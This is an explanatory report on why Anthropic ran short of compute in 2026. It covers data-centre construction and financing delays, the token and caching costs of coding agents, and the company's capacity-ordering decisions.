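Skilled workers were also scarce, and 63% of data-centre respondents in Deloitte's survey called the shortage their biggest challenge. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) adds local opposition as an obstacle and reports that even projects backed by the largest technology companies were at risk.

Chips were also in short supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. After a processor is made, a factory must join it to stacks of fast memory, a step known as advanced packaging that few factories can do. A shortage of packaging or memory can therefore hold up finished processors.

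Memory was short across the electronics industry. Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of AI compute, said in the *Scientific American* interview that memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. The few companies able to build such factories were fully booked, he said. Heim expected AI chips to take a lot of the memory supply, which would raise prices and make smartphones more expensive the next year.

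Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Nscale plans to install for Anthropic, nevertheless came out roughly on schedule. Nvidia's chief executive declared them in full production in early June 2026 and named Anthropic among the first recipients, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing* reports that Nvidia planned to start shipping in the third quarter, ship more in the fourth, and keep increasing volumes through the first half of 2027. In November Nvidia confirmed that it had shipped complete racks. The new chips brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

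Nvidia was therefore selling these chips in quantity at least a year before Monarch was due to open. Nscale could still have trouble getting its share, but the time needed to build the data center and its power plant probably explains the late-2027 date more than chip supply does.

### How often projects run late

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Sightline Climate, the research firm behind the figure, predicted that the share could reach half in 2026. One of its analysts told Latitude Media, for *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, that the 2025 projects dated from two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment, so later projects would probably face more delays.

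Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the 2026 prediction, arguing that Sightline counted mostly large, publicly announced projects, many with no realistic chance of opening that year, and missed much of what was under construction. Over six months, their own forecast for data centres that the largest US cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented space by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to defend them. The criticism of Sightline is still sound, because a press release is weak evidence that a project had a schedule.

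Estimates differ less for projects close to completion. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time, according to the American Public Power Association. The share that did not, 28%, is close to Sightline's figure for 2025. A tenant whose building is due within a year can expect roughly a one in four chance of delay, and the chance is higher for buildings due later.

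The risk is even higher for inexperienced builders. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace many real delays to newer developers whose plans allowed no extra time for late deliveries, bad weather or faulty equipment. Nscale may face the same problem, since Monarch is far larger than anything it has built.

### Fast and slow builds

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, switched on in early September 2024. Construction reportedly took 122 days, although xAI had heard estimates of two years. The company saved time by converting a warehouse, and Epoch AI thinks it may have used gas turbines before it had permits for them. A developer that starts on open land or waits for permits can't repeat this.

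Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic near New Carlisle, Indiana, is a better guide to how quickly a large company can build from scratch. Amazon announced its plans for the campus in April 2024 and had Rainier in service eighteen months later, by late October 2025. The site kept growing, and by 23 March 2026 it had computing power equal to about 690,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Epoch AI projected that this would reach 820,000 by 21 June.

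Other very large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

A site in New Jersey shows how a fast plan can slip. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised its customer, the cloud company Nebius, 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical work took much longer than putting up the walls. Satellite images from mid-December showed enough working chillers for about 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne completed the first 50 MW in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months instead of the planned four. They still call that very fast by industry standards.

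Oracle's campus in New Mexico is further behind, although Oracle has far more money than DataOne. Oracle planned to generate electricity with gas turbines and begin work in late 2026. State regulators found that the turbines could pollute too much for the simpler permit Oracle wanted, so in April 2026 it switched to fuel cells, which are cleaner. But the fuel cells also run on gas, and the pipeline to supply it hadn't been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029.

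Renting a finished building avoids nearly all of this. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, the site already housed more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. The previous user had already tested the cooling and network with real workloads. Anthropic already had software for Nvidia's chips, so it only had to set up secure access, copy in its models and check that they ran properly, which takes weeks.

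Such deals are rare because another company has to give up working chips. The deals move capacity between companies without adding to the world's supply.

A tenant can also take over a site partway through construction, as Anthropic did at Monarch after Microsoft withdrew. OpenAI similarly withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Taking over a site saves the new tenant the time already spent on permits and orders, but it must still wait for construction to finish.

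### Who pays before the building opens

Somebody has to pay for the building and the chips before the tenant can use them. Anthropic has mostly relied on outside lenders for this money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans with Google and Fluidstack, with the chips and the buildings financed separately.

Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to one of the special-purpose companies that lease TPU chips to Anthropic, enough for more than 1 GW of systems. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. They expected to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

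If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last. It earns 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The extra 2.75 percentage points compensate lenders both for lacking the guarantee and for being repaid last, so the guarantee alone must be worth less than that.

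Separate project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings for 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google supports the leases. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. It also profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs.

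Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner begins only when the lease does. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI attributes the 7.75% interest they charge partly to the risk of construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI compute. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and much of the money was in place before its revenue rose sharply. The unprotected $4.5 billion also shows that some investors were willing to lend relying only on Anthropic's payments and the chips.

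That is good evidence about Anthropic, but it comes from deals that succeeded, and Broadcom backed 87% of the chip money. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028. At the same rate per gigawatt, Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of debt, and lenders might begin to doubt its promises well before the debt reached that amount.

A lack of money can delay a particular site even when the industry as a whole has plenty. Smaller suppliers may run short of financing sooner. In September 2026, Nscale had no committed lender for Anthropic's building. Developers also need cash to get scarce equipment. Makers of on-site power systems commonly ask for 10% to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue, and a developer that can't pay loses its place to one that can.

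Epoch AI's conclusion holds for Anthropic in September 2026, when it had enough money but too few finished buildings. The capacity running that month depended on orders from a year or more earlier, and loans arranged in 2026 can't show how easily Anthropic could have borrowed when those orders were placed.

### A 400 MW site signed in August 2026

Suppose Anthropic had signed for a new 400 MW site at the end of August 2026, and the developer already owned the land, had applied for most of its permits and had ordered its transformers. The durations below are assumptions, chosen to fit the ranges above.

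| Stage | Assumed duration | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining permits | 4 months | December 2026 |
| Foundations, walls and roof | 12 months | December 2027 |
| Power supply | Alongside construction | December 2027 |
| Chip delivery | 6 months, from an order in July 2027 | January 2028 |
| Cooling, racks and network | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Testing | 1 month | June 2028 |
| Adapting the software | Alongside the other work | June 2028 |

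The site would begin useful work at the end of June 2028, 22 months after the contract. The supplier would probably hand it over one hall at a time, so Anthropic might get some of the capacity earlier and the rest later. Nscale is targeting late 2027, about half a year earlier, which is possible because it had been planning Monarch since at least March 2026.

Suppose that power arrives six months late, in June 2028. Workers can still install pipes, racks and cables, but they can't switch the equipment on. If the last two months of installation need full power, installation ends in August and testing ends in September. The site opens three months late, because the original plan had power ready three months before anyone needed it. Without that margin, the site would open six months late, in December 2028.

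At the price Anthropic agreed with Nscale, 400 MW earns about $6.5 billion a year, so if the chips sat idle for even three months, the supplier would miss around $1.6 billion in rent. Anthropic would probably not have to pay for undelivered capacity, but it would have to find compute elsewhere or do without.

The most important assumption is that the developer ordered transformers early. The average wait is 128 weeks, so to have them by December 2027, the developer must have ordered them by July 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic signed. If it had waited for the contract, the transformers would have arrived in early 2029, and the site would have opened around May of that year.

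## Why does a coding agent use so much more compute than a chat?

A coding agent sends its whole working history back to the model at every step, and a single task can take a hundred steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents fixing software bugs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code. Most of those tokens repeat text that the model has already processed, which Anthropic can handle with little compute. The difference in compute is therefore smaller than the difference in tokens, though still large.

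### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a test fails. The program, which runs on the developer's computer, sends the model the model's standing instructions, a description of each tool it may call, some notes about the project and the developer's message. The model replies with a tool call to run the test. Claude Code runs it, adds the error message to the conversation and sends everything again. The model then calls a tool to read a file, and Claude Code adds the file's contents and sends everything again.

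The loop ends when the model replies to the developer instead of making another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same design at OpenAI and notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that Claude Code has to send everything with each request because the model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI offers a way to refer to an earlier response stored on its servers, but according to Bolin, Codex doesn't use it, partly because some customers forbid OpenAI to keep their data.

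The total can be worked out from three numbers. Let *s* be the number of tokens in the first request, *g* the number that each step adds (the model's output plus the tool's result), and *n* the number of steps. The first step reads *s* tokens, the next reads *s* + *g*, and step *k* reads *s* + (*k* − 1)*g*. Adding up all *n* steps gives

*n·s* + *g·n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With a starting context of 20,000 tokens and 3,000 more at each step, the total grows like this:

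| Step | Input at this step | Total input so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 43,000 |
| 10 | 47,000 | 335,000 |
| 50 | 167,000 | 4,675,000 |
| 100 | 317,000 | 16,850,000 |

After 100 steps, the model has received 16.85 million tokens of input, although the last request contains only 317,000. On average, each token in that request has been sent to the model about 53 times. Because of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 term, doubling the task to 200 steps would raise the total to 63.7 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

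### Reading, writing and memory

A chip first processes a request's input many tokens at a time, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 runs of the model, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. Each output token keeps the chip busy much longer than each input token, which is why Anthropic charges about five times as much for output.

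For every token it processes, the model computes a set of numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. The chip stores these numbers in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole history with each new token. But the cache takes up the chip's limited high-speed memory.

A long history can take up a lot of memory. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes and a history of 317,000 tokens takes up 104 gigabytes. These values are close to those of some openly published models, but Anthropic keeps its own designs secret. A machine with 1,000 gigabytes free after loading the model could hold nine such histories at once, or about 760 chats of 4,000 tokens each. Compressing the cache would raise both numbers, but one long history would still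 take up as much memory as about 80 of those chats.

When fewer histories fit in memory, the server also produces fewer tokens per second in total. To write one token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, from memory. A server shares each fetch among many users by writing their next tokens at the same time, but long histories leave room for fewer users in each batch. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central difficulty in serving coding agents. In the paper's recordings of researchers' Claude Code sessions, the model had about 21 times as much input to process for each output token as in chatbot conversations, before any saving from reuse.

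Individual users notice some of this too. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Codex wrote about 74 tokens per second with around 12,000 tokens in its context and 55 with 185,000. Claude's speed, measured differently, stayed fairly steady until the longest contexts.

When many sessions are open, a server can run out of memory and have to discard a session's KV cache or move it to slower storage. Tiwari and colleagues point out that the usual rule, discarding the cache that has gone unused longest, works badly for agents. A session may be waiting for a test that is about to finish, and if the server discards its cache, it must rebuild it moments later. Half the sessions they recorded lasted more than 36 minutes, so this can happen many times in one session.

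### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching means keeping the KV cache after a request and reusing it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. An agent's history only grows at the end, so each request begins with the text of the previous one. In the example, each step after the first needs a full prefill for only the 3,000 new tokens.

API prices give a rough idea of the saving. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5, its recommended model for long coding tasks, at $4 per million input tokens without caching. Storing new text for five minutes costs $5 per million, and reading it back costs $0.20. If the model writes 500 of the 3,000 tokens added at each step, the 100-step task costs about $5.90:

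| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored in the cache | 317,000 | $5.00 | $1.59 |
| Repeated text, read from the cache | 16,533,000 | $0.20 | $3.31 |
| Output | 50,000 | $20.00 | $1.00 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $68.40, nearly twelve times as much. A member of the Claude Code team, quoted in Willison (2026), says caching makes products like Claude Code feasible. The team member adds that a high share of cached input allows more generous subscription limits, and that the team treats a low share as an incident.

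Actual use comes close to the example. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one organisation, found that 99.3% of Claude Code's input came from the cache, which cut the API cost by 88.6%.

A long history still adds compute and cost when it is cached. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. That is true of the text that needs a full prefill, but the model still has to compare each new token with everything stored before it. In the example, the cheap repeated reads are still the largest item on the bill. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published agent runs with caching included. Cost rose as the number of steps to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much.

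A coding agent can cost much more to run when caching fails. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave the same job to several coding agents, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash through another company's servers. The job cost $0.08 a run with a small agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The servers took 92% to 98% of pi's input from the cache but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With the same share cached as pi, Claude Code would have cost $0.20, so poor caching raised its cost about ninefold, and its larger token volume accounts for the rest of the gap. Claude Code cached well with two other models on the same service, and nothing suggests that this fault affected Anthropic's own servers.

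### What a pause costs

Anthropic deletes a cached history after five minutes or an hour without use. Subscribers get the hour for their main conversation while they are within their plan's limits. API customers pay more for an hour of storage than for five minutes, at $8 per million tokens with Opus 5.5.

If the developer in the example takes a 90-minute lunch before the last step, the cache expires and Anthropic has to process all 317,000 tokens again, more than 100 times as many as it would have processed without the break. At API prices, the input for that step costs $2.54 instead of about $0.09.

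An agent's cache can also expire when a tool, such as a slow set of tests, takes longer to run than the cache lasts (Martin, 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*). Switching models mid-task has the same effect, because each model needs its own cache.

Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began to appear after pauses of five minutes and were almost certain after an hour. Steps after a tool result took 97.5% of their input from the cache, compared with 84.4% for steps after a message from a person. Only 19% of the text that needed a full prefill was new material from users or tools. The rest was mostly old history and the model's own earlier output. They estimate that keeping the cache through every human pause would have reduced the total API cost by at most 12.8%.

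Keeping the cache longer takes up more memory, however. In one simulation, raising the cache's lifetime from one minute to one hour increased the rate of successful reuse from 85.4% to 98.6%, but it also increased the memory held for waiting sessions from 0.74 to about 5 times the memory used by active ones. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between using memory to keep idle sessions and using computation to rebuild them. Moving idle histories to cheaper storage eases this tradeoff, but loading them back takes time.

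### What researchers have measured

In the largest of these studies of everyday use, Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions contained 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, or about 294 tokens read for every one written. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 that needed a full prefill, and wrote 214. At API prices, cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost, other input 29.2%, and output 11.2%.

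Their data also provide a check on the 100-step example. The average session had 84 steps and 12.9 million input tokens. Each step typically added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, fewer than the 3,000 assumed above, but many sessions had built up a long history over several tasks. A typical session had only about 16 steps, so the example describes a fairly heavy job. The developers came from the researchers' own circle, and other workplaces may differ.

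In a more controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, and ran each model four times on each bug. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code with several exchanges, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question about what a piece of code does.

Token use also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The gap remained on bugs that all eight models solved, so it came from how the models worked rather than from harder problems. The less efficient models opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

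Kumar's 600 runs came from a public collection covering two open models and two agent programs. The median run took between 60 and 134 steps, depending on the combination of model and program. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost, while the average size of the tool results explained only 4%. This is partly arithmetic, since more steps must cost more. But the most expensive runs had smaller tool results than the cheapest ones, so long error logs don't explain their cost. The collection left out runs that reached the maximum number of steps, and the most expensive jobs in real use are probably longer than any it contains.

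The same job can also cost very different amounts on different attempts:

- Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases.
- *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each of its tasks ten times on the same code. The most expensive attempt typically used around 2.5 times as much input as the cheapest.
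- *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a spread of only 1.34 times when it repeated identical instructions, and no change in the wording of the task made the spread wider or narrower.

These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and models, and the gap between the highest and lowest result tends to widen with more attempts. In each study, the user's instructions didn't fully determine how much compute the agent used.

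Coding agents also use more compute when they fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents, including Claude Code, on bugs that needed changes in several places, and failed attempts cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Bai and colleagues suggest this is probably because models can't reliably detect when a problem is beyond them, so they keep searching and rereading.

Experts' estimates of how long a bug will take to fix don't help much in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Nearly 7% of the bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. The models' own predictions were also weak, and for all eight models they tended to be too low. Anthropic therefore can't work out how much compute a subscriber will need from the number of tasks alone.

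### What multiplies the load

When a person is directing a coding agent, the model is idle for most of the session. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 92.3% of the time was spent waiting for the user, and the model was writing for only 3.3% of it. Some people had left sessions open for days, which exaggerates the contrast. If each pause is counted as an hour at most, the model was writing for 14.5% of the time. While the agent was working on a request without interruption, that figure was 41%. An unattended agent can therefore keep the model busy for about three times as much of each hour as an attended one, even when long pauses are capped.

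A coding agent can also run all night. An average step took about 28 seconds, including the time to run the tool, so a single agent could complete roughly 3,000 steps in a day. Axios also describes thousands of requests from one autonomous agent. At the average API cost of $0.11 per step in the same data, running an agent continuously would cost about $340 a day, or $10,000 a month. A few agents running continuously could produce the "tens of thousands" of dollars in usage that Anthropic attributed to one $200 subscriber in 2025, although models and prices have changed since then.

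Developers can run several sessions at once, each with its own history in memory. Claude Code can also start subagents, separate conversations that handle part of a task and report back. A subagent begins with its own instructions and normally can't use the main conversation's cache. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, cites an estimate from Anthropic's documentation that a team of agents working in planning mode uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

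Subagents can save compute if they only divide up existing work. Ten separate jobs of ten steps each, with the same starting context and growth as before, need 3.35 million input tokens, about a fifth of what one 100-step conversation needs. Usage rises when developers use subagents to attempt more work, or have several agents examine the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Anthropic released the model in November, so it did not contribute to the shortage in September, but it shows where the company is taking the product.

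Longer reasoning adds output, the most expensive kind of token. Users can choose how much effort a Claude model puts into a task. On 50 very hard programming problems, Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 each and 30.9% at maximum effort for $19, according to Martin. But on a test of expert academic questions, the last increase in effort raised Fable 5.1's cost by 46% and its score by about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

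Larger models need more memory and more arithmetic for every token. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, but its prices hint at it. In October, Fable 5.1, then its most capable widely available model, cost two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input and output. These factors multiply, so a developer who moves to a larger model, raises the effort and opens three sessions can easily use ten times as much compute as before.

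### Heavy users and busy hours

A few very long sessions account for much of the total. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61 at API prices, the average cost $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. The top 1% of sessions therefore made up at least 18% of the total cost, and the cheaper half no more than about 3%.

Those figures describe individual sessions. The differences between people look smaller among business customers who pay by the token. Anthropic puts their average at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. Subscribers have less reason to hold back, because another hour of work costs them nothing until they reach a limit. If one subscriber in twenty used twenty times as much as each of the others, that 5% would use just over half the capacity. A weekly limit that affects only a few percent of customers can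 therefore free a substantial amount of compute.

How much it helps also depends on the time of day. Anthropic can't store Tuesday night's unused computing time for Wednesday morning, so it needs enough machines for the busiest hour. Suppose customers need 1,000 machines for ten hours each weekday and 300 the rest of the time. The average over the week is about 510, but with 800 machines the service would still slow down or turn people away every weekday.

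In this example, an agent running at 3 a.m. uses machines that would otherwise be idle, but at 11 a.m. it may delay somebody else. Both runs count equally toward a weekly limit, so the limit reduces the peak only if people cut back on daytime work. Some may instead save their allowance for working hours. The peak-hour limits that Anthropic introduced in March 2026 targeted the peak more directly. Anthropic also gives API customers a 50% discount on batch work, which can wait until machines are free. Batch jobs and customers in other time zones fill some of the quiet hours, so the real gap between day and night may be smaller than in the example.

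### Efficiency gains and growing use

Each task has been getting cheaper. Using the prices that Anthropic listed in October, the 100-step example costs:

| Model | Cache write, per million | Cache read, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | $18.75 | $1.50 | $75 | $34.50 |
| Opus 5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $25 | $11.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.90 |

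Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, eight days after the new weekly limits began, and cut the price of this task by almost half compared with Opus 5. Prices are an imperfect measure of compute because Anthropic may also lower them to compete or accept a smaller margin.

Martin provides better evidence that the amount of work per task has fallen. On a programming test called CursorBench, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Much of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but even at the old prices the newer model would have cost about 40% less because it did less work.

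Software that manages the agents and servers can save more. Claude Code can compact a conversation by replacing its long history with a summary. Doing this halfway through the example, and returning to 20,000 tokens, would cut total input from 16.85 million tokens to about 9.5 million, including the request that produces the summary. The agent may then have to reread files whose details the summary left out. For servers, Tiwari and colleagues built a system that uses the type of tool call to predict how soon a session will need its history again. In their tests, it discarded stored history up to 2.6 times less often than standard software, and sessions finished up to 3.5 times faster. Anthropic may already use something similar, which would leave it less to gain.

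Developers have responded to cheaper and better agents by using them more. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost at $6 per developer per day, or about $50 to $60 a month with Sonnet 4. By August 2026, Anthropic put it at $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. The monthly cost grew faster than the daily cost, which suggests that developers were also using the tool on more days, up from nine a month to around 15.

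Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. If the typical developer moved from Sonnet 4, at $3 per million input tokens, to Opus 5, at $5, then daily token use rose by only about 30%. A developer who stayed with a Sonnet model at the same price would have used more than twice as many tokens as before. Either way, use per developer grew, and so did the number of developers. Some companies misjudged their own demand. Axios, citing The Information, reported in May 2026 that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI token budgets for the whole year.

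Across Anthropic, growth has outpaced efficiency gains. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers training and other products as well as Claude Code, rose 76% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

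## Why had Anthropic not ordered enough capacity earlier?

Anthropic's usual lead time for compute was 12 to 18 months, so it had to order capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between the first and third quarters of 2025, when it was earning between $376 million and $1.4 billion a quarter. By the time that capacity was due, it was earning $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic had knowingly ordered less than its most optimistic forecast required, and then grew faster than that forecast.

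### Amodei's case for caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his reasoning in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 February 2026. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and annualised revenue was roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he would have to decide well in advance whether to buy enough compute to support $1 trillion in annual revenue.

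If Amodei committed to $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said the same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. Two years of fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill, while a year's delay would leave it at $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei put the full commitment at $5 trillion over five years.

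He therefore chose an amount in between and accepted some risk that demand would exceed what Anthropic could serve. He thought its orders would cover strong growth but "won't capture the full 10x a year". This is the best evidence on the question because he said it seven months before Anthropic lowered the limits, when he had no cut to justify.

The trillion-dollar example shows that ordering for the best case could ruin the company, but it is extreme. A company can also order a little more than it expects to need. By February 2026, it was already late to order capacity for that summer.

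A smaller example is closer to the decision Anthropic faced. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, or $20 billion a year at that rate. Suppose Anthropic could have had the same machines for half the price by signing a six-year contract in the summer of 2025. That would still have been a serious gamble, because it would have owed $10 billion a year, or $60 billion in all, when its revenue was running at $5.5 billion a year.

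Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, compared with the $475 billion or more of cloud purchases in its October prospectus. Business customers' contracts give Anthropic little protection, although Amodei argued that these customers are less fickle than consumers, which may be true of their habits. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum level of spending over several years.

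### What "eightyfold" growth meant

At a developer conference on 6 May 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was short of compute because it had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", according to VentureBeat. He called the growth "just crazy" and "too hard to handle", Fortune (2026) reported. In the longer quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, tenfold was the top of the planning range, which started at very little growth.

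The eightyfold figure is the growth in revenue and usage that Anthropic would see over a whole year if the first quarter's rate continued. Its revenue did not grow eightyfold in any year. A business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Tripling in a quarter fits Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year), which rose from about $10 billion at the start of January to the $30 billion that VentureBeat reported in May.

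Anthropic's highest forecast, tenfold growth a year, implied that revenue would multiply by about 1.8 in a quarter. At a rate of eightyfold a year, it multiplies by about 3, so by the end of March the business was about 70% larger than that forecast implied. That is a big error to correct in three months, but much smaller than the eightfold difference between the annual rates.

Booked revenue grew irregularly. The table combines figures from Rijo and from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the published totals and growth rates.

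| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | 109% | 19x |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | 76% | 10x |
| Q4 2025 | About $2.05bn | 48% | 5x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 131% | 28x |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | 5x |

The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 28x here rather than 80x because a quarter's revenue averages its weak early weeks with its strong late ones. For the third quarter, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gave $16.8 billion, the figure the press had reported before Anthropic filed the exact one.

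Growth had slowed for two quarters in a row by the end of 2025, so anyone forecasting from those numbers had good reason to expect less than tenfold growth in 2026. But the surge began in the first quarter of that year.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times the monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can raise it sharply. The company warned investors that revenue growth would slow, possibly a great deal.

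A business growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January would have reached about $56 billion by the end of September. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic was at about $71 billion, 26% higher. The eightyfold quarter explains the spring emergency better than the September one, when revenue was much closer to a tenfold path. If Anthropic had ordered too little capacity for tenfold growth, it would have been short in September even with revenue exactly matching its highest forecast.

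Revenue is only a rough guide to the compute a company needs. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fifteenfold while its spending on compute only quadrupled, according to Parekh. To decide how much capacity to order, Anthropic had to predict its sales, how many tokens it would process per dollar of sales, and how much processing them would cost.

### How much should a company order?

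Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *u* be the loss from ordering one unit too few, *o* the loss from ordering one too many, and *p* the probability that the units already ordered are enough.

One more unit is useful with probability 1 − *p*, which avoids a loss of *u*. It goes to waste with probability *p*, which costs *o*. The company should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

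(1 − *p*)*u* = *p·o*, which gives *p* = *u*/(*u* + *o*).

Forlini reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If it orders a dollar too little compute, it loses two dollars of revenue but saves the dollar, so *u* is $1. If it orders a dollar too much, it wastes that dollar, so *o* is also $1. The best order then has a 50% chance of covering demand. A company that follows this rule will run short half the time, so a shortage alone does not prove that Anthropic ordered badly.

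Changing either loss changes the answer. The dollar amounts below are illustrations, except those in the first row. The last column assumes that next year's demand will be between one and ten times today's, roughly the range Amodei described. It also assumes that demand is as likely to be one to two times today's level as two to four times or four to eight times.

| Assumption | *u* | *o* | Chance of having enough | Order, compared with today's demand |
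|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar of compute earns two | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 3.2x |
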